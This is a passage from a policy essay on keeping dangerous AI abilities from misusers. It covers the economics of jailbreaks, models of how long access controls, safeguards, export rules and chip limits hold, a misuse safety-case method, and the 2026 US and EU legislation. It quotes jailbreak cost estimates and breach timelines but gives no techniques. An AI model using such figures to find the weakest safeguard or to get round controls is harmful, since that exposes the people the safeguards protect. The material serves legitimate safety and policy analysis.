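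If jailbreaks do become scarce and valuable, a year without a public one could mean that nobody has one, or that the people who have one are selling it privately, as Apple's customers learned from the spyware industry. To tell which, a developer has to keep paying skilled people to attack the model and offer terms good enough that they report what they find.

### How much one break opens

DeCSS worked on nearly every DVD, so one break was enough to defeat the copy protection. With AI, the darknet argument applies in full only to universal jailbreaks. A developer with several narrow jailbreaks to fix is not in the same position as the film studios in 1999, because each jailbreak works only on some requests.

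Nvidia's limiter is the better comparison, since miners first recovered part of the speed and only later all of it. In August 2021, whether the limiter was "broken" depended on how much recovered speed counted as a failure. Whether someone has jailbroken Fable 5 likewise depends on how much of a bypass counts as a jailbreak.

### When other people bear the cost

The studios and game publishers were protecting their own revenue. A publisher that buys too little protection loses its own money, so it has a good reason to buy the right amount. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. The AI developer may lose customers or face a government order, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it doesn't pay for all the damage, so we can't assume that it will spend as much on safeguards as the public would want.

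Some AI safeguards also have to stop a larger share of people than copy protection does. One pirate costs a publisher at most one sale, so a lock that stops most casual copying is good enough. That standard is reasonable for AI misuse such as spam or petty fraud, where the damage grows with the number of offenders. It isn't good enough for biological weapons, because a single competent user could cause a catastrophe. Far fewer people want to build such a weapon than want a free film, which lowers the risk, but the developer can't assume that nobody does.

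The value of delay also depends on how quickly the possible harm shrinks. Suppose a bypass would otherwise be available from the day a model launches, and a safeguard holds it off for six weeks. If the harm people could do with it falls by 10% every week, the delay prevents

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

of the total. If the harm stays the same for two years and then stops, the delay prevents only 6 weeks out of 104, or about 6%.

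Games are like the first case, because most sales come soon after release. Hacking can be too, if defenders use the time, because each flaw that Glasswing's members fix before attackers have a similar tool makes a later bypass less useful. Biology is closer to the second case, because six weeks would make little difference to a defence that takes years to build.

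## Policies that depend on controlling access

Governments and AI companies have several policies for keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, all of which assume that somebody can control access. Outsiders have already got round most of the controls, so a policy that needs complete and permanent control will fail. A policy that needs only a few months of control may still succeed if defenders use the time.

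### What each policy assumes

| Policy | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Lets people use a model without holding its weights | The weights stay secret, and the developer can recognise misuse |
| Restricted release | Gives a model or feature to approved users only | Approved users don't share it, and outsiders can't get the same ability elsewhere |
| Export controls on a model | Bar foreigners from using it | The provider can check nationality, and no foreign developer offers an equivalent |
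| Safeguard duties | Make developers protect models above a certain level of danger | Somebody can measure both the danger and the protection, and the duties reach the weakest developers |
| Chip limits | Keep advanced chips from certain buyers, or restrict what the chips do | Dangerous work needs many advanced chips, and owners can't disable the limits |

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is an early account of the reasoning behind several of these policies. A model's weights are information that people can copy, but a running model is also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the weights. To do this, it needs use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and controls that stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

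Publishing only part of the information about a model doesn't work well as a safeguard. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information allows only good uses.

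Distillation makes a tool hard to separate from the information it provides, because a rival can rebuild part of the tool from its answers. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a US House subcommittee that the copy gets the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being copied, but the point is sound. If the rival then releases the copy's weights, the original developer's access controls no longer protect those abilities.

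Restricted release also depends on the people given access. Project Glasswing relied on thousands of employees and contractors not to share their access. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features depend on approved customers in much the same way. When the public version has the same weights as the restricted one, as Fable does, the restriction also fails if somebody finds a universal jailbreak.

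Export controls on a hosted model require a way to check which users are foreign. Anthropic had no such check in June 2026, so an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. Export controls also bind only the developers a government can reach, so an American order can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a similar model.

### How much time the controls buy

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer gives its best model to approved organisations and sells the public a version with the same weights and heavier safeguards. Outsiders can get the full abilities by reaching the restricted model without permission, which takes 3 months on average, or by finding a universal jailbreak for the public version, which takes 12. Each kind of breach happens at random, at a steady average rate, and independently of the other.

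The rates add up, so the average wait for whichever comes first is

1 ÷ (1/3 + 1/12) = 2.4 months

If another company releases an equally capable open-weight model at month 4, the protection ends then at the latest. The average falls to

2.4 × (1 − e^(−4/2.4)) ≈ 1.9 months

The controls have only a 19% chance of lasting the full four months. Different improvements help by very different amounts:

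| Change | Average protection |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 months |
| A universal jailbreak takes 24 months instead of 12 | 2.1 months |
| Nobody ever finds a universal jailbreak | 2.2 months |
| The open-weight model arrives at month 8 instead of 4 | 2.3 months |
| Unauthorized access takes 6 months instead of 3 | 2.5 months |
| Nobody ever gets unauthorized access | 3.4 months |

Perfect safeguards against jailbreaks would add only about eight days to the average time before outsiders get in, because they usually gain unauthorized access before they succeed with a jailbreak. The developer gains most by slowing unauthorized access. Once the developer has stopped it completely, the timing of the open-weight release matters most, and moving the release from month 4 to month 8 would raise the average from 3.4 months to 5.8.

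The two failures may not be independent, because a thief who steals the weights defeats both controls at once. If such a theft happens once every six months on average, in addition to the other failures, average protection falls from 1.9 months to 1.5. Doubling the time to unauthorized access then adds 0.4 months instead of 0.6, because it doesn't make theft less frequent.

A milder kind of correlation, perhaps because how careful a developer is affects both controls, has a mixed effect. If the averages stay at 3 and 12 months but the failures are perfectly correlated, the average wait for the first failure (ignoring the open-weight model) rises from 2.4 months to 3. But the chance that both controls fail within three months also rises, from 14% to 22%. This weakens protection if the restricted model has safeguards of its own, since an attacker then has to defeat both controls.

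The assumed times are probably too long. A Discord group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. But the calculation also assumes that the first breach ends all protection. This assumption is reasonable if one attacker could cause a catastrophe, but too pessimistic for ordinary crime, because the provider can close a stolen account before most criminals hear of it.

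### When a company's own rules require safeguards

Many AI companies have published frameworks that define when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, compares the frameworks of the Forum's six members. Most base their thresholds on a model's capabilities rather than on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on risk itself, which is hard to estimate. For hacking, the usual thresholds are whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help.

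The frameworks mostly leave "significantly" undefined. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person, whereas one of Meta's is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Two companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, the frameworks also contain little about highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

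### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases that rest on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases that rest on the controls around it. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to make the second kind of case, which is harder.

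Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out how a developer might do this for a hosted model. Their imaginary developer follows these steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represent one path to large-scale harm.
2. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through for the time spent, and grades each answer against what an unprotected model would give.
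3. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because that would waste their time. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.
4. The developer compares the total effort with how long real attackers would be willing to keep trying.

If there are *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*, the yearly risk is

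*a* × *D* × (average chance of success)

The average includes attackers who give up early as well as those who persist. The model's uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk if nobody had released it.

The testers' results affect the chance of success by making everything slower. An attacker who sends *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of jailbreaking and opening new accounts. After the longer time, the attacker is as likely to succeed as he would have been after the shorter time without safeguards:

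*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

In a hypothetical example, an attacker who needs 100 requests and sends five a day would take 20 days without safeguards, or 50 if safeguards add 30 days. Ten people a year try, of whom 60% would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 50, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards therefore cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.6 a year to 0.15. If attackers would have managed 0.05 a year without any model, the safeguards reduce the model's uplift from 0.55 attacks a year to 0.10.

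The developer has to update the estimate after launch because many more people start looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer keep paying testers, run a bounty, and buy jailbreaks on the black market if they are cheap enough for an amateur to afford. Each new jailbreak reduces *E*(*r*) until the developer fixes it. In the example, a public jailbreak that removed the whole delay for one month a year would raise expected successes from 0.15 to roughly 0.19. If the fix took three months, they would rise to about 0.26.

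The developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues tested this promise in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the limit because the simulated attackers needed a long time to finish their work. But the three months come from example settings, and the one-month promise is also arbitrary.

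### Where the safety case is weakest

The researchers call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but experts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist, because potential attackers are hard to survey. If 30% of the attackers in the example, rather than 15%, would persist for 50 days, the uplift would be 0.25 attacks a year, two and a half times as high.

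Clymer and colleagues consider only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. This leaves out states, experts who are stuck on one step, and groups with trainers, such as Boko Haram. Their simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although an easy method might tempt some who would not otherwise have tried.

The argument works badly for fast attacks. If a person can do serious damage with a few answers in a few days, a developer that reacts within a month is too late. Clymer and colleagues leave this as an open problem. A representative set of requests is also hard to write when there are many paths to harm, as in hacking.

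The safety case's argument that the safeguards will stay in place looks especially doubtful for the best models. It cites the developer's own commitments and adds that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A state that wanted the weights of Mythos 5 would be motivated to remove them and might well be able to. A developer could include unauthorized access and theft in the calculation, but these would be much harder to test than jailbreaks because some of the likely methods are crimes.

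A developer estimating how well its safeguards work can allow for uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions throughout. But the estimate may then raise so many false alarms that the developer stops taking it seriously or restricts honest users for little benefit. A written calculation is still better than an unsupported claim that the safeguards are strong, because outsiders can see which assumptions matter and dispute them.

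### The weakest capable model

A safety case covers one developer's model, but attackers can choose among several. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try other models until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one he can jailbreak. His cost is therefore the lowest cost among all the models that can do the job:

cost = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

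FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. If xAI made Grok as secure as Claude, an attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278. Making Claude twice as secure wouldn't change the attacker's cost.

This argument applies only to models capable enough for the attack. If only Mythos is capable enough, Anthropic's controls matter a great deal and Grok's don't. If an open-weight model is capable enough, nobody's safeguards matter much. The argument is strongest when several hosted models are capable enough but no open-weight model is. That period may be short, since open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking by only four to seven months.

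FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some developers already defend against. A government could make the standard a condition for selling to public agencies, or use it to decide which models to test first. This would probably help with the weakest hosted models. FAR.AI says the components of some successful jailbreaks can be found on public websites in about 15 minutes, so blocking those jailbreaks would at least stop the attackers who make the least effort.

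A common standard would leave several gaps:

- One capable provider that ignores it keeps the attacker's cost low, however many others comply.
- It can't protect an open-weight model on a private computer, or stop someone with a stolen key to a version with lighter safeguards.
- A company may train its safeguards to pass the known tests without becoming much better against attackers who adapt. FAR.AI holds some attacks back and plans to raise the standard over time, which should reduce this problem.

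FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of security, but a company's customers or lawyers might.

### The law at the end of 2026

In the United States, federal checks on new models are officially voluntary. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

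President Trump went further on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and agencies help to choose the partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

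Ten days later, the government's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore knows that officials have another way to stop a release. The government finalised the details of the review in August but hadn't published them by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Companies and the public may understand "voluntary" very differently.

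The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and hostile retraining. The code lists giving a model to vetted users first as one option. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to obey the Act. Developers of open-weight models would find it hard to promise resistance to retraining, because researchers have defeated the leading methods of preventing it.

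Several members of the US Congress also want binding rules. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft that Anthropic has shared with Congress.

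| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
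| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, and the events of June support that reading. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Other agencies couldn't suspend a model at all. The jailbreak Amazon reported probably wouldn't meet that test by itself, so the draft would have protected Anthropic from the kind of order it received.

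Leading AI developers may have external safety auditors before any of these bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, set up to oversee advanced AI, gave the developers until 31 December to hire them.

New laws may also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply 18 months after it passed, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading closed models by well under a year, anyone could download a model with today's best hacking abilities before the main rules applied. Binding rules would still be useful for later models.

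### Limits on chips

Large AI models need many advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments try to control chips as well as models. American controls mostly restrict sales to China, but buyers have found ways round them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China. In November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries.

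Some members of Congress want the annual defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, since otherwise another machine near the server could answer for it.

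A location check could reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but not what its owner is doing with it. A company that rents out chips legally in Malaysia would pass the check even if its customer were training a model for someone in China. Limits on what a chip may compute would be more ambitious, but Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is a discouraging precedent, because programmers disguised mining as other work.

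Chip controls can delay a rival developer, and perhaps the open-weight models it would have released, because training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of chips in huge buildings that are hard to hide. They do little about models that people can already download, since a criminal may need only one gaming computer to run an altered open-weight model.

### Gating and adaptation

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed about the danger in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but argued that trying to prevent access indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten people's freedom.

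Toner argues that the cost of the best AI keeps rising while the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. To stop novices from getting help with smallpox, a government has to control a fixed ability, which needs fewer chips every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring everyone with a garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling real nuclear weapons has been enormously expensive, and was enforceable only because they need enriched uranium.

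Toner prefers to treat the time between a new ability and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", when society can fix software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also called for work to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as more companies develop advanced AI.

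Adaptation keeps working after access control has failed. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage from each success. A better classifier protects only the model it guards, but vaccines that halved the damage from an outbreak would do so whether the attacker had used a jailbreak, a stolen key or an open-weight model.

The case for gating is that defenders need time, and restricted release can give them the best tools first. Meserole thinks small water companies, hospitals and local governments are especially exposed, because cheap automated attacks could make it worthwhile to target organisations that skilled intruders used to ignore. Some of these organisations could take years to replace old systems. The June executive order directs agencies to give them better access to advanced AI and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for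 software flaws.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while, and export controls that limit who can build enormous computing clusters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, as she describes them, want to prevent terrorists' access permanently. She says many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The camps disagree mainly about how long governments should try to keep control and how much privacy and freedom people should give up for it.

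Toner wants better forecasts as well as longer delays, because a delay is most useful when defenders know what to prepare for. Meserole's testimony gives a somewhat encouraging example. Early in 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Officials could have expected a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, though a score on a programming test doesn't show which attacks a model will make possible.

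Adaptation may be too slow. Toner doubts that it would be enough if AI advanced very quickly, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. She wrote that ordinary gaming computers could often match a leading system within a couple of years, but in hacking, people with rented servers lag by only four to seven months. In biology, defences may take longer to build than even a long delay would allow, which is a reason to start early and keep restricting access in the meantime.

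### Who decides who gets access

Many supporters of open-weight models object more to the power that access controls give to whoever approves users than to the delay. A company can leave a competitor or critic off its list, and a small firm in a poor country may never get on it. Anyone can use open weights without asking. The objection has some force, because the White House has already told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, and everyone lost access to Fable 5 because of an order that came with no public explanation.

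Shevlane replies that a company doesn't have to make these decisions alone, because it could hand them to an outside body or a government could regulate them. Developers could also let academics use a controlled interface to study how a private model works, which would address part of the researchers' argument for open weights.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let an administration punish companies it dislikes. Tom's Hardware notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic was suing. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help people whom a company or government had wrongly refused access, but they would also slow approvals and use up some of the time that gating is meant to give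 defenders.
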